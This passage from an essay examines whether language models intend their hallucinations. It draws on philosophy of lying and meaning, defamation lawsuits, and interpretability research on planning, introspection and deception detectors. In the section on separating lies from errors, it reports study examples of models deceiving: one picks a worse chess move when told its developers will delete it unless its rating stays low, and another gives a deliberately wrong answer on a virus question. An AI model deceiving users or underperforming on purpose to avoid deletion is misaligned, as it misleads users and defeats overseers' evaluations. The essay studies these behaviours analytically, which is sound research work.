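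Most people probably have the network in mind as the thing that might intend the hallucination. To intend it, the network would need a state, active while it generates the text, that represents the goal of getting the student to accept an unsupported reference and steers the text towards that goal.

The character is easiest to understand through Shanahan and colleagues' comparison with role play. Iago intends to deceive Othello, but the actor who plays Iago doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot to play a swindler, the swindler in the dialogue lies, but the network need not wish to deceive the user. In an ordinary conversation the character is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Within that role, the assistant offers the invented reference sincerely, much as a doctor in a play might sincerely prescribe a drug whose name the actor made up. The student, however,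 needs a reference that exists outside the role play.

The distinction between character and network is less sharp than the theatre comparison suggests. If the network represents the swindler's goal of fooling the user, and that representation guides what it writes, then the network itself has a state that represents a goal and guides behaviour towards it. It would then matter little to the user whether the network has the intention or only portrays it, particularly if it can send emails or spend money.

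Some writers prefer to keep the word "intention" for people. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Such a tool might still have intentions on the modest definition, where an intention is a state that represents a goal and guides behaviour, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

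Fenoglio goes further and says it is a category mistake to talk of a model's agency. He describes a hallucination as fluent text without entitlement, meaning that nothing backs the claim. He argues that people decide what counts as correct and are answerable for using the text, and that no behavioural evidence could give a model that standing. This is plausible for responsibility but less so for intention. A toddler who hides a biscuit intends to keep it, even though nobody holds her fully answerable.

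### Lie, bullshit, guess, confabulation or malfunction

Writers who dislike the word "hallucination" have proposed several replacements, each of which carries an assumption about the speaker's aims.

| Description | What the speaker does | What the speaker intends |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Asserts something it believes to be false | To make the hearer believe it |
| Bullshit | Speaks without caring whether it is true | Anything except to be accurate |
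| Guess | Gives an answer it has little evidence for | To be right |
| Confabulation | Fills a gap with a story it takes to be true | Not to deceive |
| Malfunction | Fails to do what it is supposed to do | Nothing |

Lying has the strictest requirements, because the liar must believe that the statement is false and, on the traditional definition, must intend to deceive. Ward and colleagues note that Pacchiardi and co-workers left intention out of their definition when they studied lying by language models, because they thought intention was not clearly defined for such systems. That is a reasonable choice for building a lie detector, but a positive result from a detector based on that definition does not establish an intention to deceive.

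Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) proposed the second description in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to it. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is designed to produce text that resembles human writing, and the same process produces its true and false sentences. They think that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions.

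The argument from design fits a pretrained model well, but it fits some finished chatbots less well because their output depends on signs of whether they can answer. GPT-5-mini, for example, seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, which a system completely indifferent to truth would not do.

A defender could reply that the model is sensitive only to what earns rewards, which happens to correlate with accuracy. Similarly, a politician who sticks to the facts only because journalists check them may still not care about the truth. But this analogy explains the politician's behaviour by his motives, so applying it to a chatbot assumes that the chatbot has motives too, which soft bullshit was not supposed to require.

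Scott Alexander prefers the word "guess" to "hallucination". In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares models to pupils in a test who don't know who invented the cotton gin. Answering "Thomas Edison" to any question about an American invention gives them a better chance of being right than leaving a blank. A pupil could similarly write a whole essay about Edison and the cotton gin, citing a made-up book by a historian called John Smith. Alexander suggests that few do because a tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment, whereas models feel no shame and training rewarded them for guessing.

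Embarrassment corresponds to a penalty for mistakes in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. If the essay has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, writing it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about a millionth of the reward for a correct essay, so even slight embarrassment is enough to deter a pupil. Alexander's comparison therefore explains well why a system trained without penalties would write the essay.

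Alexander's account of pretraining is less accurate. He writes that wrong guesses go unpunished during training, but pretraining penalises a network for giving the correct token a low probability, and it doesn't require the network to choose one answer. If the next word is an unknown man's surname, a network that gives "Smith" a probability of 1% and spreads the rest over other names has done well. That distribution reflects a great deal of doubt, which is lost when the sampling step picks one name and prints it without qualification. His argument therefore applies better to later training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

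If the student's reference is a guess, its falsehood is contrary to what he intends, because a guesser tries to be right. He may still mislead people by hiding that he is guessing, as he does when he cites John Smith. Alexander first called his post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because experiments had found features related to deception active during hallucinations. Friends persuaded him to change the title by arguing that the model has no better answer to conceal. That is a good reason not to call the content a lie. But if the network represents the reference as almost certainly wrong, presenting it as a known fact conceals how unlikely it is to be true.

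"Confabulation" has the opposite bias, since its medical definition excludes any intention to deceive. It would be the right word if the network contained no sign that the reference was unsupported, but if it does, the comparison with a patient who sincerely believes his own story is doubtful.

Whether the reference is a malfunction depends on what the system is for. The student and the developer want accurate answers, so for them the chatbot has failed. But a well-formed reference to a plausible study may be a successful continuation of the text. The reply can therefore be both a fault in the product and a normal result of the procedure that generates text, and neither description requires the chatbot to have intended it.

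### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's words have no meaning. They claim that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions. If they are right, the chatbot didn't intend to assert anything to the student, true or false. Its words also couldn't be a lie, a guess or bullshit, because each of these has to mean something.

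Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge her statement false, even though it is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. Her intention seems to settle what she meant by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything under some possible convention, and a speaker has to be following a particular one. The intention can be implicit, and it is enough that a thought about flying mammals explains why Sita used the word.

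Their case against models is based on how models process text. The token "bat" has the same number whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its numbers shows that they represent words, let alone bats. They write that if a model has any implicit intentions, it intends to predict tokens.

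The point about "bat" holds only where the text enters the network. Every later layer uses the surrounding words to revise the numbers that represent a token. By the middle of the network, "bat" after "the cricketer picked up his" can have a very different representation from "bat" in a sentence about caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these numbers are also open to many interpretations, but so are patterns of nerve impulses. If something outside the skull helps determine what a person's thoughts are about, something outside the network might do the same for a model.

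Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take this approach in a 2024 paper. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy has heard nothing else about Peano. She has still said something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, because its training text consists of words "with particular histories of meaningful use" (quoted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye).

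Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and hold that any such intention must be very undemanding, roughly an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument either way on whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that such a general intention wouldn't settle which sort of bat a speaker means.

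Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), does not require a model to have intentions for its output to have meaning. He draws partly on Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning through function. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts led to more hearts by pumping blood. Similarly, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it has done something useful for speakers and hearers. Statements, roughly, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. Grindrod argues that a model's output can inherit its meaning from this existing language, even if the model has no thoughts of its own.

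On Grindrod's approach, the student's reference is a meaningful statement that fails to do what statements are for. This seems the most natural way to describe hallucinations, because we can call them false without assuming anything about what the model was trying to do. It also means that a chatbot's ability to make meaningful false statements is no evidence that it intends them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the output still seems meaningful. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one. Readers do the same with a chatbot's output, and they can learn from it because they choose the interpretation that makes it most useful. They call this ersatz meaning. The reference would then be false only as the student reads it, which is enough to mislead her. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no model could intend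 a hallucination, though hallucination would remain a practical problem.

### Selected for, but not intended

Chakraborty and Masud call hallucinations a "by-product", which suggests that nothing in the making of a model favours them. This is true of many errors that pretraining causes, but not of guessing, which most grading rewards.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions on which its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. A version that guesses scores about 100 points, and a version that declines scores 0. If developers keep the higher-scoring version, they have selected for guessing. But replacing the roughly 900 wrong answers with blanks would not change the score, so those answers contribute nothing to the model's success. The model gives them only because it cannot distinguish them from the right ones.

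The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this difference with a toy that sorts balls through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, grading selects models that produce false answers, but it selects them for answering, so the falsehoods are usually a by-product even where the guessing is not.

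Human approval can favour particular falsehoods more directly. A rater who has no time to look up a study may prefer an invented reference to an admission of ignorance, and so reward the invented one. A real reference would have earned the same reward, so the reward is for being convincing. But if the rater holds a false belief and rewards agreement with it, only a false answer earns the reward, and calling the falsehood a by-product would be misleading.

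None of this selection amounts to intention. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry the flowers' pollen. Natural selection has favoured the deceptive appearance, but the orchid doesn't intend to deceive, because it has no concept of a bee.

Ward and colleagues discuss a case in which training selected for an outcome that the AI agent did not intend. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put a coin in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Training had rewarded it for getting coins, but by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test it had not intended to get them. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course to collect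 them. In a level with the coin at the far right, the two agents could behave identically and earn the same reward while intending different things.

Two chatbots might produce the same convincing reference for different reasons. One might have learned the format of references, while the other represents what the user will believe. A developer who saw only the reference and the rewards could not tell them apart. Rewarding convincing answers therefore doesn't show that a network intends to mislead, but it isn't evidence against such an intention either, since representing the user's beliefs could be one way to become convincing.

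### Where a court looked for a state of mind

American defamation law gives judges a reason to ask what someone knew when a false statement appeared. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued over a hallucination about him. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, a journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The summary included an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

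Since Walters was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, explains as knowing that the output would be false or recklessly disregarding that risk. The court looked for this state of mind in the company's staff. AEI, an American think tank, reports that the judge found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI" could have known that this output would probably be false. Knowing that ChatGPT might make mistakes was not enough. This resembles the difference between the bomber and the developer, because OpenAI could foresee errors in general without foreseeing the one about Walters.

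Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this standard would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. It gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations and to warn users about them. The court had other reasons to rule for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), another law firm's summary, adds that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

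The court's reasoning about actual malice does not settle what the network intended. Walters had sued a company, so the court had to consider the company's fault. Even if an expert had found a signal of falsehood inside ChatGPT, the court would still have had to ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

In later cases, it may be easier to argue that people within the company knew of a falsehood. James Keene, a writer and television producer, sued Google after its AI Overviews stated that he had killed three women and was serving a life sentence. He had in fact served 17 months for a cannabis offence. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, a Chinese-language news report, says that Keene had warned Google several times and that the statements remained available for at least two months. A company that has been warned about a particular falsehood can less easily claim ignorance of it. On 14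 September 2026 a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissing the case, rejected two others and allowed Keene to file an amended complaint.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, is suing Google in Delaware over outputs that falsely described him in several ways, including as a convicted criminal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck relies partly on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, routinely produced falsehoods. The judge replied that at this early stage she only had to decide whether the statement could be true.

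Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice as "sensational", and his subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". If the theory rests on the chatbot's statements about Google, Starbuck is using the chatbot as a witness to what people at the company knew. Those statements would be weak evidence without supporting documents, because a model can invent a confession as easily as it can invent a reference.

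## Experiments on what a model knows and aims at

To show that a model intended to hallucinate, researchers would have to show that it represented its statement as false or unsupported, that it represented the user accepting the statement, and that this second representation guided the text. They have tested for each of these, but seldom in the same experiment. The best evidence that a model's representation of an outcome guides its text comes from experiments on poetry, where the outcome is only a word.

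### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

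This shows that the model represented possible endings in advance, but not that they guided the line. To test whether they did, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model chose words that led up to "habit" instead. They also made it aim for "green", using a feature they had found in another poem. This change had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. When the model was about to write "like", the "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons, and a comparison is a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had injected 70% of the time.

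Some of the altered lines don't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model with the "green" feature wrote a line ending in "verdant green". The model normally plans a word because it rhymes, but here it wrote a sensible line leading to a word that didn't. It therefore seems to aim for the planned word itself, whether or not that word rhymes.

Under the modest definition, the state that represents the planned word counts as a small intention. It doesn't clearly meet Bratman's stricter standard of commitment, because both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so the model may not yet have settled on either. It also isn't an intention to be original, since "rabbit" is a very predictable word in a poem that has just mentioned a carrot.

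Training a model to predict the next word can reward planning of this kind. A member of the research team gives an example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", it needs some information about the word that follows. Nagarajan and colleagues argued that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn to plan. Both points can be true, because looking one word ahead is much easier than composing a joke backwards from its punchline.

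Other models seem to plan less than the rabbit example suggests. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a word as planned only if the plan affects both whether the word appears and which words lead up to it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones rarely planned far ahead.

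In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested whether three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, represent a coming rhyme and whether that representation guides their output. They could read information about the rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters depended on it. The other models may use attention to look back at the first line when they need a rhyme.

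By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. The two studies used different methods, and it isn't clear which describes small models more accurately. Ma and Rui's result is still a reason not to infer a goal from a representation alone.

### Asking a model what it meant to say

A model that can have a small aim might be able to report it afterwards. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He gave several Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he filled in its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

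A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Or it could draw on its internal state from just before the word appeared. To find out, Lindsey needed a pattern of activity that stood for "bread". He recorded the model's activity when he asked it to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

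He then added this pattern to the model's activity at a point before the forced word. The text did not change, so a model that only reread it should still have called the word an accident. Instead, Claude Opus 4.1 could accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern significantly reduced how often the model called the word an accident. Adding it after the forced word had no similar effect.

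Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly past the middle of the network.

The experiment shows that a model's statements about what it meant can depend on what it represented beforehand. It doesn't test whether that representation guided the output, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The altered model claimed to have intended a word it never selected, so its explanation was a hallucination about itself. So if someone asks a chatbot whether it meant to invent a reference, its answer may draw on a real internal state and still be wrong.

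Models also notice such changes only occasionally. In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

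In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. Lindsey had seen a similar pattern in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which most often named an apple or an elephant in its false alarms. A model can therefore correctly report that something happened but invent what it was.

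The ability seems to come from post-training. Macar and Yang studied its mechanism in open models and found that it was absent in base models and strongest when the model wrote as its usual assistant character. Post-training also seems to link Gemma's recognition of names with declining to answer, so in both cases it may teach a model to use information it already had.

Fenoglio argues that Lindsey's results do not bring models any closer to making commitments, because even a model that reported on itself with perfect accuracy would not thereby be answerable for what it says. But a model can have states like the features for "rabbit" without being answerable.

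A further experiment by Lindsey shows why researchers need to test separately whether a model represents something and whether that representation guides what it writes. He asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In every model he tested, activity resembled the pattern for aquariums more than when he told the model to copy the same sentence without thinking about aquariums. So a concept can be active in a model while it writes even if the text is not aimed at that concept, and the same could be true of falsehood.

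### Features related to deception

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes the stronger claim that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. He equates this with failing a lie detector test, but he does not name the researchers who found it, and it is unclear which study he means.

One possible source is the paper *Representation Engineering*, which Alexander introduced in an earlier essay, *The Road To Honest AI*. In that essay, he treated hallucination as a kind of lie that a model tells because its developers trained it to sound helpful. Another possible source is *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which is mainly about when models claim to be conscious but includes a test of truthfulness.

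The second study tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected six features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and altered two to four at a time. On a set of questions that measures truthfulness, the model's average score was 0.44 when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they amplified them.

This is good evidence that the features can affect whether the model gives true answers, but it isn't evidence that they are active when an unaltered model hallucinates, which Alexander's claim requires. Both scores also come from altered models, so they don't measure how much the features contribute to ordinary errors.

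The label "deception" on a feature also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is deceiving anyone when the feature is active. Researchers label a feature based on the text that activates it, and that text may be about deception without being deceptive. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes several features labelled "secret", "reveal" and "disclosure", and a "reveal" feature might well respond to an honest newspaper report about a scandal. The study of Llama described its features as related to "deception" and "roleplay", but a model can play a role, such as a pirate, without trying to deceive anyone.

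Separating a network's activity into features does not clearly help to detect deception either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors that used sparse autoencoder features with detectors that used the original activity of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The detectors that used features generally did about as well or slightly worse. The main exception was a set of questions whose correct answers might cause harm, where using features improved some of the detectors.

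*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offers another explanation for such signals. A detector trained on pairs of facts and lies also responded to fiction and tended to respond to negations. The author suggests that it detects when a model is doing anything other than retrieving facts. Such a detector would respond to a fairy tale, and it would respond to an invented reference whether or not the model was aiming to mislead.

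After training on additional pairs in which fiction counted as honest, the detector stopped responding to fiction. This worked for only one kind of detector, but it suggests that the network's activity differs between fiction and lies. A detector has to be trained on the right contrast to pick up the difference, and a test of whether hallucinations resemble lies would need to include fiction and honest uncertainty.

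Uncertainty could explain the signal equally well. For example, Gemma's feature for things that are still unknown tended to be stronger before its wrong answers. A detector trained only on confident truths and lies might classify uncertainty as a lie because it doesn't resemble a confident truth.

A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten cites two brain-imaging studies, by Cabeza and colleagues (2001) and by Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in which brain activity differed between true and false memories even when people were equally willing to call both true. A person can therefore be sincerely mistaken even when their brain activity differs from when they remember correctly, and the same may be true of a neural network.

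Alexander, replying to other readers, sees no fundamental difference between asserting something he is 99.99999% sure of and something he is 10% sure of, apart from social rules about how to phrase it and whether to say it at all. If he is right, a model "knows" its reference is false to the extent that it represents the reference as improbable. Researchers can look for that representation without finding a feature for deception. But a low probability is only a sign that the reference is false, and someone who guesses and hopes to be right may also consider the guess improbable.

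### Separating lies from errors

Another approach is to find out what a model believes before it has any reason to lie. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, uses this idea to separate honesty, which is saying what one believes, from accuracy, which is believing what is true. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, extended the method to 12 kinds of situation. Their procedure was as follows:

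1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example by assigning the model a role or threatening it.
3. If the answers conflict, treat the new answer as a possible lie.
4. Have another model, GPT-5, review the case and remove doubtful ones.

In one example, a model told that it is a strong chess program finds the move that leads to checkmate. When told instead that its developers will delete it unless its rating stays below 1200, the same model picks a worse move and repeats the choice when asked to reconsider. Ignorance alone does not explain the worse move, because the model found the better one under the first prompt.

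To apply this procedure to an invented reference, someone could ask the chatbot, in a separate conversation, whether the study exists. If it consistently answered no, but cited the study whenever a student wanted support for an essay, the reference would look like a lie. If its answers varied, it would have no stable belief to contradict. Many hallucinations about arbitrary facts are probably of this second kind. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when nobody had pressured it.

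Even with a neutral answer for comparison, the labels were unreliable. About 25% of them changed after GPT-5's review, rising to 46% for cases in which models judged a statement differently because they were told it was their own. Some of the supposed lies were probably random changes of answer. A hint about the user's opinion moved some answers towards that opinion and others away from it, and the original labels counted every move towards it as a lie.

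*Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) instead separates deception from hallucination by whether the model has the relevant knowledge. The researchers collected more than 4,000 answers about people and other named things, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two using the network's activity. The classifiers were right 81% of the time. The researchers also used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to confirm that the model held the answer in about 76% of the deceptive cases.

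Knowledge alone is a poor test of lying, because models often hold the right answer and still fail to give it. Someone who accidentally calls an old friend by the wrong name knows the right name and isn't lying. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by how certain the model is as well as by whether it holds the relevant knowledge. To show that a model is lying, researchers would have to show why it didn't give the stored answer.

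False explanations raise the same problem. Hopkins and colleagues starred the correct answers in a few example questions, then starred a wrong answer in a new question. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled these justifications lies. But the model conceals nothing if the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the reason for the choice, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

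Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of such a gap in Haiku's arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough total along one path and works out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolbooks teach this method, and the model's training text presumably included it. The model learned to add and to explain addition separately, so it can give a false explanation without meaning to hide anything.

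If lies had a common internal signature, a detector trained on some kinds of lie should detect others. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability worked well on another, but not on factual lies. The detectors seem to have learned features specific to each situation. A common signature could still exist, since a detector might miss it when the labels are this noisy.

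### When different aims produce the same words

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that these labelling problems are fundamental. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, and which they explicitly distinguish from hallucination. Calling a reply strategic deception requires claims about both the model's beliefs and its goals, and the reply's wording alone may not establish either.

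One of their examples comes from MASK. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, which MASK would label as dishonest. Several combinations of belief and goal could produce that reply:

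| What the model represents as true | What it aims at | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| There was a breach, and the President is asking about it | Making him believe there wasn't | A lie |
| The scene is fiction | Writing a convincing scene | Storytelling |
| The user wants it to play a discreet agent | Following the instruction | Obedience |
| The documents are safe | Informing him | An honest mistake |

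Gemini's reply suggests it was telling a story, since it described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether prompts like this were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models judged most MASK prompts much less likely to occur than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The researchers caution that asking such questions may draw a model's attention to how artificial a prompt is.

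A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to this identity and was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false statements were honest. This undermines the use of a model's answer to a neutral prompt as a record of what it believes, because the belief may change with the prompt.

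Smith and colleagues also gave a Gemma model a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have been trying to and failed to withhold the explanation.

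The same difficulty affects hallucinations, because whether an answer is worth giving depends on both the model's confidence and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model states a false date. It might have been 90% confident and treated a mistake as four times as bad as a right answer is good, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. Or it might have been 30% confident and treated a mistake as one-fifth as bad as a right answer is good, which makes answering worthwhile above about 17%. The date alone doesn't show whether the model was overconfident, as in the first case, or careless, as in the second.

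Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the situation. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably not responding to what the owner believes. Similarly, researchers could tell a chatbot that the student will look up every reference. A model that invents references to convince her should then change its behaviour, while one that has merely learned the format of a reference might keep inventing them. A change would still be ambiguous, because the warning might just prompt the model to be more accurate.

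Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning plainly stated a plan to deceive, it would be much better evidence of intent than the answer alone. Smith and colleagues consider such statements useful for labelling examples, but the written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. A detector tested only on examples labelled this way might also miss deception that models don't put into words.

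Looking inside the network does not avoid the problem entirely, because researchers need examples of known deception to check whether an internal detector works. The experiments on poems were easier because their target was a word. Researchers could replace it and see whether the new line changed to match. To show that a model invented a reference to mislead the student, they would have to find where the network represents what she will believe, alter that representation, and see whether the reference changed.

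## Whether creativity requires intention

A planned rhyme is a very small aim, and a model might write a whole poem without a larger one. Whether that poem could be creative depends on what creativity requires of its maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people call products, processes and persons "creative", and much of the disagreement is about which of these uses is basic. Intention may not matter if a creative process is simply one that leads to new and valuable products, but it may matter a great deal if a product counts as creative only when the right kind of process made it.

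### Judging by the product

Psychologists mostly judge creativity by the product. Their standard definition requires it to be new and valuable, however it was made. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) quote the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who holds that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". The philosopher Jack Glickman had already argued in *Creativity in the Arts* (1976) that we should focus on the artistic product rather than the process.

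By this standard some models do well. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan describes a study by Guzik and colleagues that used the Torrance Tests, the most widely used tests of creative thinking. GPT-4 took the verbal part eight times, and its best performance equalled or beat the best of 24 students on the number, variety and originality of ideas. Langland-Hassan thinks that anyone who still denies GPT-4's creativity must make the awkward claim that the test is invalid, or valid only for people. But the second claim isn't very awkward, since an arithmetic test can be a reasonable measure of a child's grasp of numbers even though a calculator's perfect score doesn't show that it grasps them.

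The maker still matters on the product view, because novelty depends on history. Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguished ideas that are new in all of history from ideas that are new to the person who has them. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because Newton didn't copy it. Similarly, a model might compose a poem or recite the same poem from its training data, and a reader who saw only the poem couldn't tell which. To find out, the reader would have to examine how the model produced it, looking for copying rather than intention.

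Boden's position is hard to classify. According to the encyclopedia, she was willing to call natural processes creative, which suggests that creativity doesn't require a purpose. But Pearson and colleagues report that in 2014 she called AI's creativity merely "apparent" and chose a working definition that excluded it.

### Judging by the maker

Berys Gaut is the best-known defender of the view that creativity requires agency. In his example, which Pearson and colleagues quote, you accidentally knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original painting. Gaut says you were not creative, because the painting was purely the product of luck. He also denies that a tree acts creatively when it grows an elegant canopy, since it has no beliefs or desires.

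In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue that anyone who calls a product creative is also judging how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an arrangement of stones on a beach. If you called it creative and then learned that the waves had moved the stones there, you might still find it attractive, but you would have to stop calling it creative.

Stokes and Paul argue in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we don't praise anyone for what they do by accident. They conclude that since it isn't clear that image generators are agents, it isn't clear that these programs are creative.

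Defenders of this view differ on what the maker must have. Helliwell notes in *Can AI create with flair* that Gaut, in ruling out pure luck, requires "at least a relevant purpose" and doesn't mention intention. Stokes and Paul require agents who are responsible for what they bring about. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, adds curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge. Pearson and colleagues reject the agency requirement, which they describe as acting on goals that the agent consciously represents and desires.

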